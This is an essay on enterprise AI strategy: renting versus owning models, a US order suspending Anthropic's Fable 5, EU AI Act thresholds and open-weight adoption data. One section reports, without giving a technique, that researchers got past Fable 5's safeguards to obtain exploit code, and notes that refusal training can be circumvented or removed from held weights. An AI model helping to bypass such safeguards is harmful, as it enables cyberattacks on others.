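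A further essay in July was about leakage. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reports Nadella's complaint that companies are "paying twice", once for tokens and again with the know-how in their prompts and corrections. How far this is true depends on the contract. Anthropic's terms restrict training on users' conversations, but terms can change. With Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Keeping data isn't the same as training on it, but a customer with strict confidentiality rules might have had to do without the model.

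Nolan calls Nadella "a bit self-serving", because Microsoft sells the cloud environments and switching software that he recommends. Sofi explains that when customers buy two products together, the seller of one benefits if the other falls in price. Microsoft once licensed its MS-DOS operating system to every maker of personal computers, the makers undercut one another, and Microsoft kept more of the profit. If companies can easily swap AI models, model developers will likewise have to compete on price, leaving companies more of their budgets for computing and tools from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella says he wants to build the shared platform on which every company runs its own learning system.

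The charge is fair, though Microsoft has conflicting interests. It owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and cheap, interchangeable models would presumably reduce its value. Sofi still thinks the advice is worth taking. His more useful objection is that a learning loop built in one cloud becomes tied to that cloud's storage and tools, so the company may end up depending on Microsoft, Amazon or Google instead of a model developer.

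### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from accessing either model. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department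 sent the letter, and calls the order unprecedented.

The directive didn't bar Americans. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

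On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day, but the wider group of Mythos 5 partners still had to wait for access. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was not publicly known what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government about foreign users.

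Fable 5 also behaved slightly differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A coding job that had run smoothly on 11 June could therefore switch models halfway through in July.

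The episode shows that a company can lose a frontier model within hours, through no fault of its own. It was a mild test, because few firms can have built much on two models that had been out for three days, and those that had could go back to Opus 4.8. A company would suffer far more if it lost a model that had run its service desk for a year and no similar model was available.

### How companies responded

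Yash Patel heads Applied Compute, which sells custom models and trained a legal model with Harvey. *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026) reports that Patel said the cut-off showed why companies should own their models. He added that his company had received more interest in the past month than in the whole previous year. But the article came out on 17 June, five days after the order, so most of that month had passed before anyone lost access.

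Most reports of how customers responded describe a search for substitutes. In *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, Palazzolo reports that developers and executives said building on Fable 5 had hurt them, and that developers were increasingly interested in open models. *Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu as fallback candidates for companies outside the United States, and compares them to the backup suppliers that hardware buyers approve in advance. A company looking for a fallback that week needed a model it could use without further training, since training takes months.

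There is little sign of a rush into training. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites a count of more than 151,000 models that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so a surge in late June or July is unlikely. However, the count includes copies that developers have only compressed, and it excludes models that companies keep private. Fortune (2026) reports that, in spending data from the payments company Ramp, the share of businesses paying for platforms that serve open models rose modestly between January and July, but these businesses may not have trained anything.

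Price was probably a stronger motive than fear of another order. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, attributes Fable 5's weak adoption after its return to its price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Pinterest says in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that it trains open models on its own data because they give better results on its tasks and cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed models. Forrester, a research firm that thinks the moment for fine-tuned models has arrived, says they should solve the problems of slow responses, unpredictable costs and laborious upgrades, of which only the last is a matter of control.

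### What protects a firm against withdrawal

A company can hold a model's weights without anyone having trained them on its data, as Thomson Reuters does with GLM-5.2, which it runs on its own system. It can also have a custom-trained model and still depend on a supplier. Harvey's 2024 case-law model was a heavily trained version of GPT-4, which left Harvey dependent on OpenAI. Reddit built its moderation model by training Amazon's Nova and depends on Amazon in the same way. If a supplier withdraws such a model, the customer loses the training too.

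The table compares three ways to prepare. It assumes that the company runs the models in the last two columns on its own servers.

| Event | Several rented general models | Untrained open-weight model | Custom-trained open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier withdraws its model | Switch to another | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| A government restricts several suppliers | May lose them all | Keeps working | Keeps working |
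| A supplier changes how its model behaves | Switch, or test again | Changes only when the firm decides | Changes only when the firm decides |
| A supplier raises its price | Switch to another | No effect | No effect |
| A supplier keeps prompts and answers | Possible | Not possible | Not possible |

The last two columns are identical. Every protection here comes from holding the weights, and training adds nothing to it.

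Renting from several suppliers is the cheapest option, and for most firms it would have been enough in June. If two suppliers each failed for 19 days a year, at times unrelated to each other, both would be down together for about one day a year (19 ÷ 365 × 19). But this estimate doesn't hold for failures with a political cause, which can affect several suppliers at once. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the US government's request. A firm that wanted the newest models from both companies could have had neither, so at least one supplier should be in another country or offer open-weight models. Switching also takes preparation, because models use different formats and respond differently to the same instructions.

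An open-weight model offers more protection, since nobody can recall a file that a company has already downloaded. A government can still forbid the model's use, and Palazzolo notes that companies doing business with the government are exposed to this risk. The Chinese report therefore goes too far in claiming that no political contest can shut down a model on a company's own servers. A firm without suitable processors can rent the same model from a hosting company. If that host fails, another can run the same weights, so the firm avoids most of the retesting.

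None of these arrangements makes a company independent. A manufacturer that runs Qwen on Nvidia processors still relies on an American company for hardware and a Chinese one for the next version of the model. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, call self-sufficiency in AI development practically impossible and note that people use "AI sovereignty" to mean very different things.

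Control is a reason to train a model when a closed model is good enough for the job and the available open-weight models aren't. Training may then close the gap and let the firm stop renting the closed model. C3 AI's programming system could be such a case. The argument depends on a real gap, though, and for legal work GLM-5.2 had almost closed it before Thomson came out.

A firm may also want control over how a model behaves. Because Thomson Reuters held Qwen's weights, it could make the model more politically neutral for about $1,050 in computing, at $5 per processor-hour, without using any of its private documents. Holding the weights would also let a security company remove refusals that interfere with legitimate work. Such changes can have side effects, however, as the Thomson model's weaker resistance to arguments built on overruled cases suggests.

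### Permissions, deletion and citation

Holding knowledge in weights also takes away some kinds of control. Suppose the bottling firm has a confidential report about the cracked covers, which its lawyers and senior engineers may read but its dealers may not. All of them use the same assistant. A retrieval system can search only the documents that the person asking has permission to open:

y = M(x, R(x, K(u)); θ)

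Here K(u) is the part of the collection that user u may see. A dealer's search does not return the report, so the model cannot reveal it. If the firm instead trains the model on everything, the report affects θ, and every user gets the same θ.

The firm could train the model to refuse dealers' questions about the covers, but people find ways around refusals. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Amazon's researchers still got past one of them within days. A manufacturer shouldn't expect its own refusal training to be harder to get past.

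Training a separate model for each combination of access is safer but soon becomes impractical. With five restricted collections, employees could have up to 32 combinations of access, each needing its own weights. A company could instead train one small set of LoRA weights per collection and combine them as needed, but accuracy on IBM's support notes fell sharply when Rakotonirina and colleagues combined three such sets.

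Retrieval systems can leak too. If the software copies a file into the index without its access list, or nobody updates the list when an employee changes jobs, people who shouldn't see the file will be able to find it. An administrator can correct the permissions as soon as someone notices.

Data is also harder to delete from a model than from a retrieval system. To remove a former customer's service history from a retrieval system, the firm deletes the files, the matching chunks in the index and any saved copies. To remove it reliably from a model, the firm has to go back to a version that was not trained on the records and repeat the later training without them. It also has to destroy every version that was trained on them, including any stored by a platform such as Forge. On the earlier estimate, the computing might cost the bottling firm only about $3,500 each time, but the firm would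 also have to retest the whole model. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances, so a firm that trains on customer or staff records should expect such requests.

The third weakness is citation. An answer from the model's weights doesn't come from a particular page, and even Thomson searches Westlaw for its citations. The model can search for a supporting page after it answers, but finding one doesn't prove that the answer came from there, and the page may be an old edition with the same mistake as the answer.

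These objections apply to facts and confidential records. They hardly matter for a model trained to write working code for an in-house system or to put the safety warning first. A firm can train a model on skills and on material that every user is allowed to see, and use search for documents that are restricted or likely to change.

### Duties that come with ownership

A company that rents a model leaves much of the security work to the supplier. Anthropic trained and tested a new classifier within three weeks of the Amazon report. A company that runs its own model has to find and fix such weaknesses itself, or wait for someone else to publish a fix, and then test that the fix hasn't broken anything. It also has to guard the weights. Although anyone can download the original Qwen, a thief who steals a copy trained on the bottling firm's service reports may be able to extract much of what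 those reports contain.

The EU's AI Act also places legal obligations on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission treats this threshold as an indication of a significant change, and when it published the guidelines it expected few modifications to reach it.

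A run of 200 billion tokens, the amount in Thomson's continued pre-training, is normally far below the line. In the earlier estimate of 6ND operations for training, N here counts only the weights used for each token. Continued training of the same model leaves N unchanged, so only the number of tokens, D, matters:

D(new) > D(original) ÷ 3

By this measure, training on 200 billion tokens would make the firm a provider only if the original model had trained on fewer than 600 billion, as BloombergGPT did (569 billion). If Qwen3.5 trained on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed but realistic figure for a recent model, the firm's 200 billion would be 0.7% of that, and it would need 10 trillion to reach the threshold.

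Reinforcement learning and other stages also count, so a firm has to add up the computation for the whole project. Thomson's final training run used somewhat under 5 × 10²³ operations. On the same assumption about Qwen3.5, training the original model took about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or about 1.0 × 10²⁴, so Thomson Reuters would still be below it by a factor of two.

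The answer can change if the firm neither knows nor can estimate how much computing was used to train the original model. The guidelines then apply one of two fixed thresholds, depending on the original model. The threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or 3.3 × 10²², for an ordinary general-purpose model. It is 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model in the Act's highest risk class, which normally means one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 200-billion-token stage alone, with 17 billion weights in use, takes about 2.0 × 10²² operations, which is below both thresholds. Training on the same text with a model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token takes 8.4 × 10²² and exceeds the lower threshold, as Thomson's full run would. A firm that expects to train heavily should therefore choose a base model whose developer has published its size and the number of training tokens.

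A firm that does become a provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only its own modification, so it doesn't have to account for everything Alibaba did. If the original is in the highest risk class, the firm must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The bottling firm's training on rewritten manuals would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, a twentieth of the lowest threshold, so the firm wouldn't become a provider. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, apply whether a company trains its own model or rents one.

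## Whether general chatbots are being replaced

The duties of a model provider would matter to many more companies if training a model became normal practice. One could read Forge as a sign that this will happen and that general chatbots are being replaced. The blogger mathewsachin (2026) came close to this view in *Mistral Forge enterprise AI*, writing that while most AI companies were racing to build the biggest model, Mistral had launched a product that "bets the future belongs somewhere else entirely". Salamanca's interview with VentureBeat showed that Mistral's own position was milder, and the company still sells general models.

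The idea combines the claims that agents are replacing the chat window, that specialised models are replacing general ones, and that companies are replacing rented models with their own. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the bottling firm's engineers might stop typing questions because an agent reads fault codes straight from the machines, but that agent could still run on a rented general model.

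### Agents and the chat window

Usage data most strongly supports the claim about agents. Much of this data comes from Vercel, a web hosting company whose AI Gateway gives developers a single connection to many companies' models. Endigest's *AI Gateway production index*, a summary of Vercel's first report on the gateway's traffic, puts agents' share of all tokens at 59%, about double what it was six months earlier.

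Agents look less dominant if one counts requests instead of tokens. According to Host Hunters' *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*, just under a quarter of requests in May ended with the model calling a tool, but those requests used well over half of the tokens. On average, they used more than three times as many tokens as other requests. An agent also makes many requests to finish one job. Suppose that 24 of every 100 requests end in a tool call, and that an agent typically makes eight such calls before giving its final answer. Only three agent jobs would then account for 27 of the 100 requests, and the other 73 would be unrelated to agents.

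Not all of the 73 would be chats, since a program that sorts emails also sends single requests. Vercel's data also leaves out questions typed into ChatGPT's own website. The figures show that agents now do a large share of the work that developers pay for, but not whether people are giving up chatbots.

### Specialised models against general ones

Lacroix argued for Forge by saying that customisation lets a small model concentrate on the topics a firm cares about. *AI value chain*, an essay on the blog of the AI company Shisa AI, describes a test by the hedge fund Bridgewater that supports him. Bridgewater chose document-analysis tasks that its own investors consider trivial. Frontier models scored around 50%, and much higher but still below 80% when given prompts written by Bridgewater's experts. Bridgewater then trained a Chinese open-weight model on examples labelled by its experts, which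 scored 84.7% at about one-fourteenth of the running cost.

Bridgewater tried hard to get the general models to work, so its comparison is better evidence than one with an unprompted model. On 1,000 documents, the trained model would make about 153 mistakes and the best general model more than 200. Bridgewater attributes the difference to its experts being unable to put their judgement fully into written instructions. Reddit trained on moderators' past decisions for a similar reason.

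The result dates from June, and the leading AI companies have released stronger models since. A firm could also avoid training by giving a general model the labelled examples most similar to each new document. The difference in running cost may last longer than the lead in accuracy, though Cursor lost its price advantage within seven months. At Bridgewater's ratio, a firm that spends $14,000 a month on a frontier model would save $13,000 of it, but would have to pay for the experts' labelling and any retraining from those savings.

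Vercel's customers mostly seem to be replacing general models with newer general models. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that 81% of July's tokens on Vercel's gateway ran on models that had not been there six months before. Host Hunters reports that most applications that made at least a million requests used 11 or more models. Dividing work among models is a kind of specialisation that requires no training. For example, a developer can send a difficult diagnosis to an expensive model and a routine email to a cheap one.

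Specialised models could still be more common than this traffic suggests. The gateway connects applications to AI developers' models, so the figures would normally exclude a model that a bank trained and ran on its own servers.

### Turck's case for renting some models and owning others

Matt Turck, a partner at the venture capital firm FirstMark, made a more moderate prediction in November 2026, summarised in *Rent the frontier model, own the one trained on your work* (Neely, 2026). In Turck's account, companies began by renting models from an effective duopoly of frontier labs. That worked until they adopted agents, which use far more tokens than chat, so a company's bill grew with its success. Turck expects companies to keep renting frontier models for general work, and to own smaller open-weight models trained on their own work, which he thinks will be faster, cheaper and better at that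 work.

The training material would come from traces, the records of what an agent tried, which tools it called and where it failed. Most companies throw traces away. Turck argues that a company could turn them into practice tasks, and that a model trained on those tasks becomes more valuable the more the company uses it.

Turck has a financial interest in this prediction. FirstMark co-led a $30 million investment in Remanence, a Paris start-up founded in 2026 that sells this kind of training (Chaturvedi, 2026, *Remanence Raises $30 Million in Seed Funding*). Remanence collects traces from a customer's agents, including failures and corrections, and uses reinforcement learning to improve an open-weight model for the customer's tasks. The customer keeps the weights. Turck fairly concedes that doing this well takes people who have built training environments before, and that most of them work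 at a handful of labs, but this scarcity also gives companies a reason to hire Remanence.

A trace alone is not enough to train on. At the bottling firm, a trace might record that an agent read the page on F-2317, skipped the pressure check and told the engineer to replace the valve seal, but not whether the machine then ran properly. The firm would have to collect that result for thousands of repairs before a grader could tell good advice from bad. Some suppliers also restrict customers from using a model's answers to train competing models, so the firm should check its contract first.

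Keeping traces makes sense even for a company that never trains a model. *Save the trace*, from another investment firm, SignalFire, points out that traces can reveal an agent leaking data or calling a tool it shouldn't. A company also needs them, it notes, when a regulator or customer asks why an agent did something. A senior engineer who reads twenty failed traces may also find that one misleading instruction caused most of the failures, and correct it the same day.

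Cheap general models already exist, which weakens Turck's argument about cost. Tunguz's *Model release exhaustion* reports that the mix of models customers used on OpenRouter, another gateway, cost about $0.50 per million tokens in mid-August, while Fable 5 cost $20. If the bottling firm's agents used a billion tokens a month, Fable 5 would cost it $20,000 and the cheaper mix $500. After switching to the mix, the firm could save at most another $500 a month by using its own model, which wouldn't pay for one engineer. But the cheaper mix scored about 23% below the best available model on a general index. Turck's argument works for a company with a very large volume of work that only expensive models do well.

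The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital observes in *Own Your Intelligence* that AI labs are moving into applications while application companies move into training, so a company may need to own more of its model to control its product. This competitive concern is real for a company like Harvey or Cursor, whose suppliers can sell a rival product, but not for the bottling firm, whose AI supplier is unlikely to compete with it.

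### What the open-weight figures count

Use of open-weight models has grown rapidly, which could be read as a sign that companies are moving from renting models to owning them. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that their share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from below 10% in December 2025 to 36% in July and 56% in August. By October it had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

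Spending tells a different story. Open-weight models received only 14% of the estimated spending in August, so closed models took $86 of every $100. The average price of a closed token relative to an open one follows from the two shares:

(86 ÷ 44) ÷ (14 ÷ 56) ≈ 7.8

Customers may well send harder jobs to closed models, so the ratio doesn't mean that a company can cut its bill by seven-eighths by switching. The ratio was higher in June, when Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reported that open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens and under 4% of spending, which implies a ratio of at least 9.8. Open models can also become more expensive. In mid-August the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. But the average price of a token on the gateway still fell by 23.2%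 that month as customers moved to cheaper models, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

Vercel's sample included more than 200,000 teams in its first report, but it covers only developers who chose to use a gateway. Tunguz warns that OpenRouter's figures exclude purchases made directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Vercel's figures do too. The omission probably inflates the open-weight share, since a company that uses only Claude has little need for a gateway.

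A few heavy users can also account for most of the tokens counted. In June, when open-weight models already accounted for 29% of tokens, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research. DeepSeek's models accounted for 22.6% of all tokens that month, more than three-quarters of the open-weight total. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in August that enterprise adoption was still at an early stage.

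Most importantly, a developer who calls DeepSeek through a gateway is renting DeepSeek. The developer's company doesn't hold the weights and hasn't changed them. The 56% therefore measures a move from expensive rented models to cheap rented ones, and says almost nothing about custom training. Other adoption figures have the same limitation:

| Figure | Who is in the sample | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
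| 56% of tokens in August (Vaughan-Nichols) | Applications on Vercel's gateway | Use of open-weight models |
| One in eight in June (Constellation Research) | Vercel's enterprise customers | At least one open-weight model in production |
| 6.1% in July, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune) | Ramp's customers that spend on AI | Payments to platforms that serve open models |

Hugging Face, the site where developers publish open models, has the closest thing to a count of how much training happens. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses its data to track how often people download each model and which ones they fine-tune. This data can show that Qwen is a more popular base for fine-tuning than Llama, but not how many companies train models, because one enthusiast may publish fifty fine-tuned models while a bank may publish none of the models it trains.

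### How far open models lag

Companies that want to own a model usually start from an open-weight one, so the gap between open and closed models limits what they can achieve. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, the best open model scores three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's general index and costs 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its report plainly describes the weaknesses of open models.

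Mozilla and Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the frontier by about four months. Thomson Reuters needed three months to turn Qwen3.5 into Thomson. A firm working at the same speed would launch a model with general abilities about seven months behind the frontier, unless its training had also improved them.

The gap varies a great deal by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly matches closed models at building websites, but in a test of professional work that experts graded, Fable 5 led it by 92 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. The chance that the higher-rated model wins a comparison is

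1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

so experts would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 times in 100. The difference is larger for long documents. When the task was to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. A million tokens is about eight of the bottling firm's manuals. The firm could avoid much of this weakness by searching for the right pages instead of loading whole manuals.

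These comparisons date from around 1 September, and newer closed models have come out since. By 2 November, an index from the data company Databricks, based on traffic from thousands of enterprises, listed GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 among the closed models in use.

Open models also reach production less often than closed ones, with a gap of 12 percentage points in Mozilla's developer survey. The first edition surveyed 1,494 developers in May, according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*. Half of the developers in the September edition used both kinds of model, which fits Turck's picture of a mixture but doesn't show that they had trained the open ones. Mozilla attributes the production gap to poor tooling rather than a lack of capability. Its own figures mostly support this. Among respondents, 27% complained of high infrastructure costs, 24% of maintenance and 23% of difficult deployment,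 while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

Another 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising. This figure doesn't show how many had trained a model, because some may have looked into it and given up, and developers who fine-tuned a model without trouble wouldn't be counted. Infrastructure and maintenance are also costs a company takes on when it stops renting a model, so the survey suggests why many would be slow to switch.

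### General models inside the agents

General models run many of the agents that were supposed to make the general chatbot obsolete. Clay, which sells software for finding and approaching customers, has its own agent but also lets people connect its data and tools to outside agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Latent Space's *How Clay Builds GTM Agents* reports that use is split almost evenly between Clay's agent and outside ones, and that Clay wants both to give about the same results.

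This arrangement makes improvements easy. If the bottling firm connects its spare-parts database to a general agent, the agent can start checking that same afternoon whether a valve seal is in stock. If a better model comes out a month later, the firm can switch to it and keep the connection. A custom-trained model can also use a new tool, but it hasn't been trained on that tool, and training on the firm's tools was one of the main reasons to customize the model. One of Patience's doubts about Forge was based on the flexibility of general agents.

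Andy Triedman, an investor at Theory Ventures, argues in *For AI Agent Fleets, the Model Is Rarely the Bottleneck* (Bronsdon, 2026) that context, not intelligence, limits most agent work. On this view, an agent that gives the wrong torque value usually lacks the current manual, and giving it the right page would help more than using a smarter or specially trained model.

Bridgewater's test is the best reply to Triedman. Its experts wrote down as much of the context as they could, and the general models still got more than a fifth of the answers wrong. The disagreement is partly about how much of a company's expertise its people can put into words. The bottling firm's torque settings can be written down in full, so a general model needs only the manual, but a senior engineer may be able to explain rather little of how they judge which fault reports to take seriously.
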